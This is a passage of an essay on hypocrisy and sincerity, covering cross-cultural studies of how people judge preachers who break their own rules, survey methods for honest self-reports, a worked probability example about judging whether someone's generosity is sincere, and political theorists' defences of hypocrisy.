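Most participants in these experiments lived in North America or Europe. Suppose Haruka lives in Osaka and, like Anna, tells her friends that she wants to be generous. Even if the two women got the same results on the same tests, we might have to draw different conclusions about them.

The size of the gap between words and deeds may also vary by culture. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (2008) tested this in four studies. People from individualist cultures overestimated how generously they would share a reward or donate money, and how reliably they would avoid being rude. People from collectivist cultures, which put more weight on the group, were generally more accurate about themselves. Both groups were roughly accurate about their peers.

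A smaller gap between predicted and actual giving doesn't make someone more generous. If Anna predicts that she will give $20 and Haruka predicts $11, but both give $10, they differ only in what they say about themselves. A test that measured sincerity by the size of the gap would rate Haruka as more sincere because her prediction was more modest.

### How much people mind the gap

In *Hypocrisy and culture* (2018), Effron, Markus and colleagues asked whether people everywhere object equally to someone who breaks a rule after preaching it. They distinguished two views of the self. In the *independent* view, which they consider more prominent in North America and Western Europe, a person has a true core that stays the same no matter who they are with. In the *interdependent* view, which they consider more prominent in most other places, roles and relationships are part of who a person is.

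In the first study, 88 Americans and 65 Indians read online about three people who had done something wrong. A man who worked for a safety charity drove far above the speed limit on holiday, a journalist copied two sentences from a book, and a teacher used drugs while abroad. Participants rated each person, learned that the person had earlier preached against the same misdeed, and then gave a second rating. On a six-point scale of condemnation, the Americans' average rose from 4.29 to 4.82, while the Indians' fell from 4.69 to 4.31. The Indians had started out harsher, so they weren't simply more tolerant of wrongdoing.

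Another study gave 357 students in the United States, Japan and Indonesia a story about an employee whose job included campaigning against smoking or reckless driving. On holiday he broke a no-smoking or safe-driving law. Some students read a version in which he had campaigned against that same behaviour, and others read one in which he had not.

| Study | Country | Extra condemnation for breaking a rule one had preached (standard deviations) |
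|---|---|---|
| Same people, before and after | United States | 0.69 |
| Same people, before and after | India | −0.33 |
| Different people in each version | United States | 1.36 |
| Different people in each version | Japan | 0.83 |
| Different people in each version | Indonesia | 0.61 |

The Japanese and Indonesian effects are smaller than the American one, but they are still large. The rating scale was less reliable in those two countries, which makes effects look smaller than they are. A rough correction gives 1.4 for the American effect and 0.9 and 0.7 for the other two, so most of the difference remains.

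Effron and colleagues think the difference lies in how people explain the preaching. An employee who ignores safety rules might urge others to follow them in order to win a promotion, or to keep colleagues out of trouble and help the boss. In cultures where people see themselves as interdependent, the second explanation should come to mind more easily, and the preaching then looks like concern for others rather than feigned virtue.

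They tested this with 192 Americans and 186 Indians, who read about the speeding driver and said why he had led a safe-driving campaign. On a scale from −3 (generous) to +3 (selfish), the Americans averaged 0.78 and the Indians 0.39, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. People who gave more selfish explanations also condemned him more. Both averages are on the selfish side, so the Indians were also suspicious of the man's motives, but less so than the Americans.

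This study also failed to replicate the main effect, as learning about the campaign did not raise the Americans' condemnation detectably more than the Indians'. Effron and colleagues suggest that asking for explanations first led everyone to consider reasons they would otherwise have overlooked. That is possible, but this study was more than twice the size of the first, so the contrast between Americans and Indians may be smaller than it first appeared.

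The last study used real managers instead of stories. At an international business school, 228 students from 46 nations rated how closely their latest manager's words matched his or her deeds, and how much they trusted that manager. Each extra point for matching went with 0.54 points more trust for the United States, the most independent country in the range, and 0.19 points more for Venezuela, the least independent. These figures come from a line fitted through all the countries, with about five students from each. The students had all chosen an international school, so they may differ from most people in their countries.

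In most of the stories, the preaching was part of somebody's job. Anna and Haruka have no such duty when they tell friends that they want to be generous, so these results may not apply to them. According to Effron, O'Connor and colleagues' *From inconsistency to hypocrisy* (2018), whether a speaker comes across as a hypocrite depends on whether they seem to be claiming moral credit they haven't earned, and someone who reads out the company's safety policy claims very little.

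### Later comparisons

In *Culture, Status, and Hypocrisy*, Dong, van Prooijen and colleagues (2022) compared people in the United States and China in two preregistered studies with 1,374 participants. Americans judged high-status people who didn't practise what they preached more harshly than Chinese participants did. This fits the idea that people can see preaching as a service to the group, since they often expect leaders to promote its standards.

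But *Interdependent Versus Independent Inconsistency* (2024) found in six experiments that Koreans saw more hypocrisy than Americans did when one person stated a view and someone close to that person, such as a child or spouse, acted against it. This was apparently because the Koreans thought that people in a close relationship share responsibility for each other's actions. If Haruka's friends think the same way, her husband's stinginess could damage her reputation for generosity even if she gives a lot herself.

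It is also unclear whether views of the self explain the differences. *Beyond East and West Differences* describes research by 71 researchers, covering 55 cultural groups in 33 countries, that challenged the division of the world into independent and interdependent cultures. In the first study by Effron and colleagues, scores on questionnaires about independence did not explain why Americans and Indians reacted differently, though the team considered those questionnaires poor.

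Another possible explanation is that some cultures are more comfortable with contradiction. Setionago (2026), in *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change*, reports a study that found this way of thinking is strongest in East Asia and is not just another form of collectivism. Someone who thinks this way could forgive a gap between words and deeds without believing that the preacher meant well. This would explain Japan better than Latin America, where Effron and colleagues' model also predicts a weaker link between consistency and trust. Several causes may be at work, and a person's country is a poor guide to which ones apply to them.

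### A mirror in the head

Tests of sincerity usually remove observers and assume that people then stop thinking about how they look to others. In 2008 the psychologist Steven Heine and his colleagues cast doubt on that assumption, using the kind of mirror that had made Batson's coin users fairer. As Narita and Ishii (2020) explain in *My Voice Capturing My Attention to Myself*, North Americans who could see themselves in a mirror rated themselves less positively and cheated less on a task. The mirror made no difference to Japanese participants, who behaved as if they were always in front of one. Heine's team concluded that Japanese people habitually see themselves as others would see them.

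If that is right, being alone affects Anna and Haruka differently. If both gave $10 in public and $10 in secret, Anna's secret gift would suggest that she doesn't need an audience, but Haruka may have imagined one. An experiment that varied only who was really watching would underestimate how much Haruka cares about her reputation.

The evidence is too weak to assume this. Heine's study had only about 30 people in each group. Narita and Ishii gave 98 Japanese students an envelope of coins and let them pay themselves for the puzzles they had solved, while nobody appeared to be checking. Of the 34 students without a mirror, 19 (56%) took too much, compared with 14 of the 32 (44%) who could see themselves. Narita and Ishii treat this as no effect, but with so few students, the data are compatible with the mirror lowering the rate of cheating by as much as 36 percentage points or raising it by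 as much as 12.

Across the two studies, 59% of the students without a mirror or a recording took too much money. If they imagined an audience, it was not very strict, or perhaps they imagined that it couldn't see into the envelope. The share fell to 40% among students who heard recordings of their own voices while they worked. These students also rated fairness as less important, which suggests that some people respond to greater self-awareness by lowering their standards.

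In *Online Academic Cheating in Young Children and its Prevention*, Onishi and Kanakogi (2026) gave five-year-olds in Osaka a test with an answer sheet nearby and told them not to look at it. The study had 37 children in each group.

| Who or what the child could see | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| A supervisor in the room | 8% |
| A supervisor on a screen, who couldn't see the answer sheet | 35% |
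| The same, plus live video of the child | 14% |
| The same, plus a cartoon character | 32% |

Seeing themselves seems to have made these children more honest, so perhaps Japanese people acquire the "mirror in the head" as they grow up. But the overall difference between the three online groups fell just short of statistical significance. The experimenter also told the children that the live video was how the supervisor saw them. They may have behaved better because the video reminded them of her, in which case the experiment tested the effect of a real audience.

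### Licensing in different regions

Culture might also affect moral licensing, in which people behave worse after a good deed. In *Moral licensing: a culture-moderated meta-analysis*, Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017) sorted licensing experiments by region. A positive effect means that people behaved worse after a good deed, and a negative effect means that they behaved better.

| Region | Number of effects | How many were published | Average effect (d) |
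|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 52 | 52 | 0.51 |
| Western Europe | 44 | 9 | 0.24 |
| South-East Asia | 5 | 0 | −0.37 |

All five South-East Asian effects come from Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch's own unpublished research in Thailand. Each is based on 111 participants, so all five may come from the same people. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch suggest, but did not test, that South-East Asians pay less attention to the immediate present, so a recent good deed matters less to them than staying consistent.

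Publication bias could also explain the difference between North America and Europe, because every North American effect was published and most of the European ones were not. The data also contained the errors that Kuper and Bott corrected. A Canadian effect recorded as more than 3 had been entered twice, and some replications had the wrong sign. With those errors fixed, the published effects average about 0.4 in North America and 0.3 in Europe, and nine European effects are too few to establish a gap that small. Kuper and Bott also concluded that culture changes the size of the licensing effect, but they used a cleaned version of the same data, so their result is not independent evidence.

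For now, we shouldn't adjust a licensing test for culture. If a Thai woman keeps giving after her first gift and an American woman stops, we can't tell from these averages which of them is behaving unusually for her country.

### Honne and tatemae

Japanese has everyday words for what a person privately feels or wants (*honne*) and the stance she takes in public (*tatemae*). The psychiatrist Takeo Doi described tatemae as the conventions a group agrees on, and honne as the motives and opinions each member keeps while going along with them. Effron and colleagues discuss Doi's related pair, *omote* (the "front" self) and *ura* (the "back" self). Both selves count as authentic, and people admire the skill of knowing when to restrain the back self.

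Suppose Haruka's manager proposes an office collection for flood victims and she calls it a wonderful idea, though she privately thinks the money would do more good elsewhere. Her colleagues know that people say such things to support a group decision. She does support the decision and pays her share, so she hasn't misled anyone. English speakers do something similar when they write "Dear Sir" to a stranger.

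Haruka may even be acting on a sincere ideal, though not the one her words describe. If she would still want to spare her manager embarrassment when nobody gave her credit for it, she sincerely wants to be considerate. Her honne isn't necessarily a better guide to the person she wants to be. It might be a wish to keep the money and go home early, which she would disown if she thought about it.

A hypocrite can also exploit the convention. If Haruka praises generosity to a foreign visitor who takes her literally, and then uses that impression to borrow money, she is taking advantage of a false belief. The judgment depends on whether her listeners understand what kind of statement she is making.

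### The thief of virtue

People outside the West also object to false virtue. In the *Analects*, Confucius calls the "village worthy", a man whom everyone in the district considers good, a thief of virtue.

Mencius, who lived more than a century after Confucius, explains the charge. Critics of the village worthy can find no specific fault in him. He seems loyal and honest, he follows the customs of his time, and everybody likes him. Because he also believes he is right, he can never learn real virtue. Mencius has him say that people should live as their own age does, and that being thought good is enough. Schwitzgebel's professor, who aims to be about as good as his colleagues, has much the same attitude. Confucius hated such people because they are easily mistaken for the virtuous, as weeds are for young grain.

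The village worthy has no visible gap between his words and his deeds. Mencius compares him with wildly ambitious people who constantly praise the ancients but don't live up to their own words. The village worthy mocks them for this, yet Confucius would rather teach them than the village worthy. On this view, someone who openly fails to meet a high ideal may be closer to virtue than someone who easily meets a low one.

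These texts show that a tradition which values social harmony can also condemn people who live for approval, though they aren't evidence of how people in China or Japan judge their neighbours today. Elsewhere in the *Analects*, a student asks about a man whom everyone in his village likes. Confucius answers that it would be better if the good people liked him and the bad people disliked him. This is a useful test for Haruka as well as Anna, because someone who only wants approval has little reason to accept being disliked by anyone.

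### Changing the tests

Researchers should first find out whose opinion matters to the person. For Anna it may be her friends, so an anonymous gift removes the main audience. Haruka may care more about what her family or colleagues think, so a gift hidden from her friends but not from her husband would still have an audience that matters to her. If people would also judge her by what her relatives do, researchers should make sure nobody can trace the gift to her household.

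Observers can't remove an audience that Haruka imagines, but they can check whether it controls her by seeing how she acts among new people, as with Anna's move to the thrifty city. If Haruka changes jobs and her private giving soon follows her new colleagues' opinions, her secret gifts were weaker evidence of sincerity than they seemed.

The best test compares how a person acts in public and in private, and also compares that person with people from the same setting who don't profess the ideal. Comparing Haruka's questionnaire answers with Anna's is much riskier, because people tend to rate their own generosity against that of the people around them. A generous woman in a very generous town may give herself a low score. "Setting" should mean more than nationality, since Effron and colleagues expect working-class Americans and members of many religious groups to be more interdependent than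 other Americans, and Anna might belong to either group.

A gap shouldn't count against someone's sincerity if she was speaking for a role or a group and her listeners knew it, because she hasn't professed an ideal of her own. Researchers need to ask her again in a setting where she can disagree without embarrassing anyone. They should ask what she wants to be like as well as what she feels, because honne may reveal only her feelings. If Haruka tells her sister, with no duty to say so, that she longs to be generous, and then keeps her money whenever giving is private and affordable, the gap is as much evidence against her sincerity as it would be against Anna's.

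## Putting the evidence together for one person

Suppose Anna is going to work abroad for two years and asks her sister Clara to look after her money. Clara has to decide how much to give to charity on Anna's behalf, so she needs to know whether Anna means what she says about generosity. Before Anna leaves, Clara can ask her about it, find out how much she would pay to be seen giving, and see whether her behavior changes with who is watching. Clara then has to combine what she learns without counting the same evidence twice.

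Clara should start by asking Anna to say specifically what generosity would require of her, such as giving away 5% of her income each year. A specific standard is easier to check, and it may also be a better guide to behaviour. In three of the experiments in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, people's own standards of fairness correlated with their behaviour at 0.55 to 0.78, much more closely than moral identity correlates with moral behaviour. Some of those people may have chosen a standard to fit what they had already done, so Clara should ask before Anna makes the choices that Clara wants to judge.

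### Asking Anna

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus distinguishes two ways people give flattering answers about themselves. *Impression management* is deliberately making oneself look better to others, while *self-deceptive enhancement* is sincerely holding too favourable a view of oneself. If Anna says she gave $400 last year and knows it was $40, she is managing Clara's impression of her. If she honestly remembers giving about $200, she has deceived herself.

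In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984), Paulhus compared people's scores on several questionnaires when they answered anonymously and publicly. Answering publicly raised scores most on the questionnaires most closely tied to impression management. Privacy should therefore reduce Anna's deliberate exaggerations, but it will have much less effect on the ones she believes.

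Psychologists have also written questionnaires to detect people who flatter themselves. A typical item is "I always obey laws, even if I am unlikely to get caught." Hardly anyone does, so psychologists assume that people who agree with many such statements are exaggerating. Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, tested this with 41 samples of people who had also played games in which they could share money or cooperate. High scorers should have behaved less generously than others if they were mostly pretending, and more generously if they were mostly as good as they said. The correlation between scores and generosity was 0.04, which is practically zero. It was 0.07 when the money was hypothetical and 0.02 when it was real.

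*Dishonest responding or true virtue?* (2015) found that people with high impression-management scores cheated less on an anonymous task. Clara could easily mistake an honest sister for a fake if she relied on an impression-management questionnaire.

Changing how she asks is more promising. *Unraveling honest responding* (Zaal, Ongena and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 experiments on reducing flattering answers, all published between 2017 and 2021 and conducted in Western populations. The table shows how many papers found a significant reduction with each of seven methods.

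| Method | What the person does | Papers that found a reduction | Usable for one person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List experiment | Says how many statements on a list she agrees with, but not which | 13 of 20 | No |
| Randomised response | Draws a card that tells her to answer truthfully or to give a fixed answer | 1 of 3 | No |
| Combined questions | Gives one answer to a sensitive question and a harmless one together | 7 of 10 | No |
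| Indirect question | Says what a typical person would think or do | 5 of 7 | Barely |
| Forgiving wording | Answers a question that makes the bad answer easier to give | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| Request for honesty | Agrees to answer honestly | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Bogus pipeline | Answers while believing that a machine can detect lies | 1 of 3 | Yes |

These counts show how often a method worked, not how well, and they depend on what researchers accept as success. In many of these studies, the researchers didn't know the truth, so they assumed that more confessions meant more honesty. Zaal and colleagues warn against this assumption because people who misunderstand the instructions can also raise the number of confessions.

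Clara cannot learn much about Anna from methods that hide individual answers. In a list experiment, people report only how many statements they agree with. One group sees four harmless statements, and another sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I give to charity mainly so that people will think well of me." If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive one. But if Anna sees all five and answers "three", Clara cannot tell whether the sensitive statement is one of them.

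Combining questions reveals slightly more. An experiment in *Nothing but the truth?* paired a statement about crossing the road against a "Don't Walk" sign in plain sight of a child with the statement "I was born in November or December." In this format, called the *crosswise model*, people say only whether their answers to the two statements are the same or different. About one person in six is born in those months. If a share π of people have crossed the road like this, the share whose answers are the same is:

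π × 1/6 + (1 − π) × 5/6

Suppose 70% say their answers are the same. Then π is 20%. A person who says her answers are different has a 56% chance of having crossed, and a person who says they are the same has about a 5% chance. Clara would learn more from this than from a list, but she still couldn't be confident that a person who says "different" has crossed.

Indirect questions have a different weakness. If Clara asks why people in general give to charity and Anna says "to look good", Anna may be describing herself or may just have a low opinion of other people.

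The bogus pipeline does give an answer for each person. In one version, an experimenter taped sensors to people's cheeks and wrists, told them that the sensors picked up muscle movements linked to lying, and ran a fake calibration test. Roese and Jamieson (1993), in *Twenty years of bogus pipeline research*, combined 31 studies and found that the procedure made answers less flattering on average. The evidence from three newer papers is weaker, but three papers are too few to overturn the older result. Clara would have to lie to her sister to use the procedure. It should also work only on lies, since a fake lie detector gives Anna no reason to change an answer she believes.

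That leaves forgiving wording as Clara's best option. She could ask, "Some people would like to give more and can't at the moment, and others would rather spend their money on other things. Which is more like you?" All four papers on this method found that it worked, although two came from the same team, which had asked people whether they were following pandemic rules. Anna might also choose the answer that the wording seems to favor. Clara can check by asking again a few weeks later with the options the other way round.

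### Telling an AI instead

Anna might speak more freely to an AI because she doesn't expect it to be shocked or to gossip. Answering on a screen isn't enough to make people more candid. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, a set of three meta-analyses, found almost no difference in socially desirable responding between computer and paper questionnaires (an effect of 0.01).

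People seem to open up more when they think no human is listening. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, participants talked to an animated interviewer about their health and feelings. Those who believed it was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things and less impression management than those who believed a person was controlling it.

The results differ when the AI is judging people. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applying for a job, a college place or a paid research pool. In one study, people rated on a seven-point scale how analytically they approach tasks. Their ratings averaged 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. Expecting an AI assessor raised the average more than twice as much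 as expecting a human one.

This happened because people believed an AI would value analysis over intuition. When Goergen and colleagues asked participants to consider that the opposite might be true, the difference between AI and human assessors disappeared. The difference shrank but did not disappear when a human would make the final decision.

In an exploratory part of the same study, people facing an AI also played down how much they consider ethical and social matters. If that result holds up, Anna might understate to an AI how much she cares about generosity because she thinks it favors answers about efficiency, so even an unflattering answer may not be candid.

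Research on AI job interviewers is also mixed. Goergen and colleagues cite work by Suen and Hung in which how much people faked depended on how the AI appeared to them, how transparent it was, and whether a human interviewer was also involved.

People also change their behaviour when they think an AI will learn from it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Participants who knew that their choices would train an AI acted in ways that would teach it to make fair offers, and they kept doing so after the training ended. Such choices may be better evidence of what people want an AI to do than of how people normally behave.

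If Clara uses an AI to interview Anna, she should tell Anna that her answers will have no consequences and who will read them. Clara is still the audience if Anna knows that Clara will read the transcript.

### Putting a price on being seen

Clara can also find out how much Anna wants other people to know what she gives. In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022) measured this in money. In some of their experiments, people earned points for charity by working at a task. Before they started, they said how much they would pay to have their score revealed to other participants or kept hidden, for each of 18 ranges of possible scores. The payment rules gave them a reason to answer truthfully.

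In *Replication Report*, Fries (2023) reran the analysis, corrected two minor coding errors and confirmed the conclusions. The report's fitted curves give the following prices. A minus sign means people would pay to keep the score hidden.

| Who took part | Average score in private | Price of revealing 500 points | Price of revealing 1,500 points | Score at which the price is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
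| People online | 808 | −$0.05 | $0.77 | about 540 |
| Students in a Berkeley laboratory | 990 | −$1.53 | $1.45 | about 980 |
| A class at Boston University | 816 | −$3.47 | $0.07 | about 1,480 |

People online placed little value on recognition. In the Boston class, a student with an average score would have paid about $2.40 to keep that score hidden, perhaps because classmates see each other again. Yet the chance of recognition raised scores by 13% to 14% in all three groups. People may work harder to avoid embarrassment as well as to win admiration.

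Clara could ask Anna how much she would pay to publicise her gift to her friends, or to hide it from them, if she gave nothing, $20 or $100. Suppose Anna would pay $2 to hide having given nothing and $3 to publicise a gift of $20. Giving $20 rather than nothing is then worth $5 to her in reputation with those friends. Since the gift costs $20, her reputation with them can't be her only reason for making it. But the $5 could be enough to make her give $20 instead of $8 if she finds it hard to choose between the two.

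Estimates for one person are rough, and Fries advises against relying on them too much. Fries found that some people valued recognition only for very high scores, while others mainly wanted to avoid being seen with very low ones. When Fries applied a stricter test of whether people's answers were consistent, 164 online participants failed it, compared with 42 under the original test. Anna might also bid less than recognition is worth to her because paying to advertise a good deed looks vain, and even a high bid wouldn't rule out a sincere ideal.

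### What Anna's gifts depend on

Clara's next step is to see what Anna gives in different situations. Here is an invented example:

| Situation | Anna's gift |
|---|---|
| A collector asks, and her friends see what she gives | $20 |
| A collector asks, and nobody can find out what she gives | $8 |
| The same, but she can quietly avoid being asked | $2 |

The public gift then splits into three parts:

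- Depends on the audience: (20 − 8) / 20 = 60%
- Depends on being asked: (8 − 2) / 20 = 30%
- Depends on neither: 2 / 20 = 10%

The split depends on the order in which Clara changes the conditions. Suppose she also tests a situation in which Anna can avoid the collector without her friends knowing, but they would hear about any gift, and Anna gives $17. If Clara starts from the $20 gift, first lets Anna avoid the collector and then removes the audience, being asked accounts for only $3 (15%) and the audience for $15 (75%). Both calculations are correct. Being asked matters less to Anna when her friends are watching, so no single percentage describes its effect.

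One gift in each situation is also far too few. Clara should repeat each situation several times in random order, with similar charities.

Even then, the percentages describe only Anna's conduct. They don't mean there is a 10% chance she is sincere, or that her ideal is 10% sincere. Someone who wants to be generous but has a weak will might give the same amounts, because she needs her friends' attention to do what she already thinks she should. She might even bring a friend along for that reason. Part of the $12 that depends on the audience could also come from a wish to set an example.

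### From conduct to sincerity

To estimate whether Anna is sincere, Clara has to compare how likely each piece of evidence would be if she were and if she weren't. Dividing one probability by the other gives a *likelihood ratio*. A ratio above 1 favours sincerity and a ratio below 1 counts against it. In this invented example, Clara considers only two possibilities, that Anna's ideal is sincere or that it is reputational, and starts by thinking them equally likely:

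| What Anna does | Chance if sincere | Chance if reputational | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an effort that nobody sees | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Takes the quiet exit | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Changes when shown that she falls short | 50% | 25% | 2 |

Clara multiplies her starting odds of 1 to 1 by the three ratios:

1 × 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3

The odds are now 3 to 1 in favour of sincerity, a probability of 75%. Clara can believe this and also believe that 90% of Anna's public gift depends on being watched or asked. She shouldn't add the $2 gift to the calculation as a fourth piece of evidence, because the calculation already includes the quiet exit.

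The ratios are the weak point, because no experiment can supply them directly. Researchers have never had a group of people whom they knew to be sincere. Clara has to guess the ratios, and she should check how much her guesses change the answer. With more sceptical ratios of 1.5, 0.3 and 1.2, the answer falls to 35%. With more generous ones of 5, 0.7 and 3, it rises to 91%. The answer also depends on her starting estimate. If she had initially thought there was only a 20% chance that Anna was sincere, the original ratios would bring her to 43%.

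So 75% is a rough summary of Clara's judgment. It might justify giving away a modest sum that Anna could easily replace, but not emptying her savings.

### When two results share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the results are independent once we know whether Anna is sincere. In practice they rarely are.

Suppose Anna likes to think of herself as generous. That could lead her to make an unseen effort and also to change when Clara confronts her, even if she doesn't hold the ideal sincerely. In that case, once Clara has seen the unseen effort, the change tells her less than it seemed to. Perhaps 40% of insincere people who make unseen efforts would also change when confronted, rather than the 25% of insincere people in general. The last ratio then falls from 2 to 50/40, or 1.25, and the odds become:

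1 × 3 × 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.875

That is a probability of about 65%. If the two results came entirely from the same cause, so that the change added nothing, the odds would be 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

A shared cause can also raise the probability that Anna is sincere. Suppose her unseen effort was a secret standing order that used up her budget for giving, and she took the quiet exit because she had nothing left to give. A sincere and an insincere person in that position would be about equally likely to leave, so the exit should multiply the odds by 1 instead of 0.5. The odds that she is sincere become 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

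Clara can reduce the problem by using tests that have little in common. Three tests in the same week that all involve the same charity, such as an anonymous gift, a quiet exit and a confrontation, might measure little more than Anna's opinion of that charity. If Clara can't spread the tests out, she should work out the answer with and without the doubtful result and report the range.

### Common mistakes

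A lapse doesn't prove insincerity, because sincere people lapse too. It is evidence of insincerity only to the extent that insincere people are more likely to lapse. Suppose 70% of people who sincerely hold an ideal of generosity will refuse at least one collector this month, as will 90% of people who profess it for their reputation. The likelihood ratio is 0.78, so seeing Anna refuse one should lower Clara's estimate of the chance that Anna is sincere from 50% to 44%. A lapse is more informative if it was easy to avoid, if Anna had time to think about it, and if she shows no wish to do better next time.

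**Applying a group average to one person.** In the study by Goergen and colleagues, the average participant claimed to be 0.43 points more analytical when facing an AI assessor than without one. Clara can't find Anna's true score by subtracting 0.43 from her answer, because Anna may not have adjusted her answer at all. An average can help Clara choose her starting odds, provided it comes from people like Anna and measures the trait Clara is judging. The share of people who report a coin toss honestly is a poor guide to the share who sincerely want to be generous.

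**Ignoring self-image.** Even when no one else is watching, Anna still has her self-image to protect. In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, people who had given less than they themselves considered fair tended to remember giving more than they had. This held after controlling for scores on one of the questionnaires designed to detect flattering answers, so a wish to impress the researchers doesn't seem to explain it. Clara should therefore trust receipts over Anna's memory, even when Anna is plainly trying to be truthful.

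Clara's calculation allowed only for a sincere Anna and an Anna who wants other people's approval. She could add an Anna who would be satisfied with believing she is generous, and start by giving each of the three a one-in-three chance. If this third Anna has a 40% chance of making an unseen effort, a 50% chance of taking the exit and a 30% chance of changing when confronted, multiplying the chances for each possibility gives 0.09 for sincerity, 0.03 for reputation and 0.06 for self-image. On the same evidence, Clara's confidence that Anna is sincere falls from 75% to 50%, and there is a 33% chance that Anna gives in order to think well of herself. Seeing whether Anna reads an unflattering evaluation of her favourite charity would help Clara tell whether she is sincere or motivated by self-image.

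## Whether to keep an ideal held for reputation

Suppose Clara's tests had pointed the other way and left her fairly sure that Anna professes generosity mainly because her friends admire it. That wouldn't mean Anna should stop professing it, because in the invented figures for her gifts, she gives a collector $12 more when her friends are watching.

The best-known defence of people like her is a maxim by François de La Rochefoucauld, a seventeenth-century French nobleman: "Hypocrisy is the tribute that vice pays to virtue." His word was *hommage*, which the English translations on the quotation site WIST render as either "homage" or "tribute". A tribute requires giving something up, whereas homage can be as little as a bow.

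### What the hypocrite pays

The maxim could mean that hypocrites acknowledge the right standard, that they spread it to others, that pretending restrains their own conduct, or that pretending trains them to become better people.

The easiest thing to show about people who profess an ideal for reputation is that they acknowledge a standard, but this is also worth the least. *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* argues that anyone who makes a moral claim is committed to a universal version of it, which also applies to them. One of its examples is Ted Haggard, an evangelical preacher who frequently condemned homosexual sex from the pulpit while secretly having it. Haggard did commit himself to a rule, but if the rule was wrong, his listeners would have been better off if he hadn't endorsed it. La Rochefoucauld's description of hypocrisy as the homage vice pays to virtue assumes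 that the standard is a good one, and as Hanson pointed out, some people's ideals include racial purity. Anna may not even be acknowledging that generosity is a virtue. If she uses "ought" in Hare's inverted-commas sense, she acknowledges only that her friends approve of generosity.

There is better evidence that reputation restrains conduct. In Butera and colleagues' experiments, for example, people made more effort for charity when others might see their scores. A standard might also restrain people who routinely break it. Overcoming Bias' *Defenses of Hypocrisy* includes a passage on the "Victorian compromise", under which officials kept laws against prostitution but did not really try to enforce them vigorously. It compares these laws to speed limits, which most drivers sometimes break but which arguably stop them from driving much faster. The drawback is that the officials enforced the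 laws selectively, by unstated norms, so they could choose whom to punish.

If Anna's praise of generosity does some good, her friends have a reason to keep generosity as a *public norm*, which they would go on expecting and praising whatever anyone's motives are. Making generosity part of Anna's character, so that she wants to give even when she is alone, is a much bigger step and needs a different argument.

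### The harm done by hunting hypocrites

In *Ordinary Vices* (1984), the political theorist Judith Shklar argued that liberal societies worry too much about hypocrisy and should treat cruelty as the worst vice. She based part of her case on what happens to an argument once people accuse each other of hypocrisy.

*Judith Shklar on hypocrisy* (Nyhan, 2005) reproduces Shklar's account of a quarrel about war. The "dove" cannot convince the "hawk" that the war is wrong, so he accuses the hawk of caring only about his party's fortunes. The hawk replies that the dove is a moral show-off hiding a private weakness. Neither charge addresses whether the war is justified. Shklar thinks such charges are effective because contempt for hypocrisy is the only thing the two sides still have in common. In *The Politics of Sincerity*, Markovits makes a similar complaint about voters who look for "straight talk".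 They focus on whether a politician is sincere when they should ask whether the politician's statements are true and what they would mean morally.

If Anna says people should give away 5% of their income and a colleague points out that she gives far less, the colleague may be right about Anna, but that is no reason to think 5% is too much.

Shklar also feared that constantly exposing moral hypocrisy harms the person who does it. According to Gambino (2018), she thought Nietzsche's brilliance at it led him into misanthropy and contempt for liberal democracy. His case is weak evidence about other people, but those who conclude that all generosity is fake might well give less themselves.

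Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, objects that hypocrisy is a form of deception and that no vice is more dangerous to democracy. In *Hypocrisy and Democracy* (2004), he argues that citizens cannot hold their leaders to account without truthful information about what those leaders have done and intend to do. He is surprised that Shklar, who insisted on accountability, defends hypocrites.

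Thompson's objection seems very strong when politicians hide what they did and much weaker when they hide why they did it. Voters need to know whether a minister took money from a hospital fund, but they can usually manage without knowing whether a minister who built a hospital cared about the patients or wanted public recognition. Shklar's warning is most useful when only the motive is in doubt, because an investigation may never end and wouldn't change what anyone should do about the hospital.

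### People who need one another

Ruth Grant's defence of political hypocrisy in *Hypocrisy and Integrity* (1997) starts from the fact that politicians depend on people they compete with. A politician's allies want different things from her and may want her job. She can't force them to help, and they won't help out of affection, so she has to win their trust, which she can't do by telling them what she thinks of them. Grant draws on Machiavelli, who thought a prince would be ruined if he had no friends or if he relied on his friends' promises.

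Tillyris (2015), in *The Virtue of Vice*, goes further, arguing that politicians differ in both their interests and their ideas of a good life, and that discussion cannot reconcile these differences. So anyone who promises different groups that all their hopes are compatible must be pretending. Tillyris concludes that hypocrisy sustains a good political life, and that it is a lesser vice because a ruler who can win people over needs less violence.

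One of Tillyris's own examples shows the danger. Cesare Borgia had his deputy, Remirro de Orco, use cruelty to impose order on the Romagna, a region of Italy. Borgia then kept up an appearance of righteousness by letting Remirro take the blame and having him killed. The pretence protected the man who had ordered the cruelty, whereas the argument says it should have replaced the cruelty. Tillyris accepts that some hypocrisy is dangerous, such as politicians' denials that they have abused public funds, but doesn't think this justifies trying to eliminate all hypocrisy.

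Grant's argument works best when everyone involved knows roughly what is going on. Two rivals who praise each other at a press conference mislead hardly anyone, and Haruka misleads nobody when she calls the office collection a wonderful idea. The argument can't justify hiding an injury from the people who suffered it, because they never had a chance to agree to the pretence.

### Knowing that one is pretending

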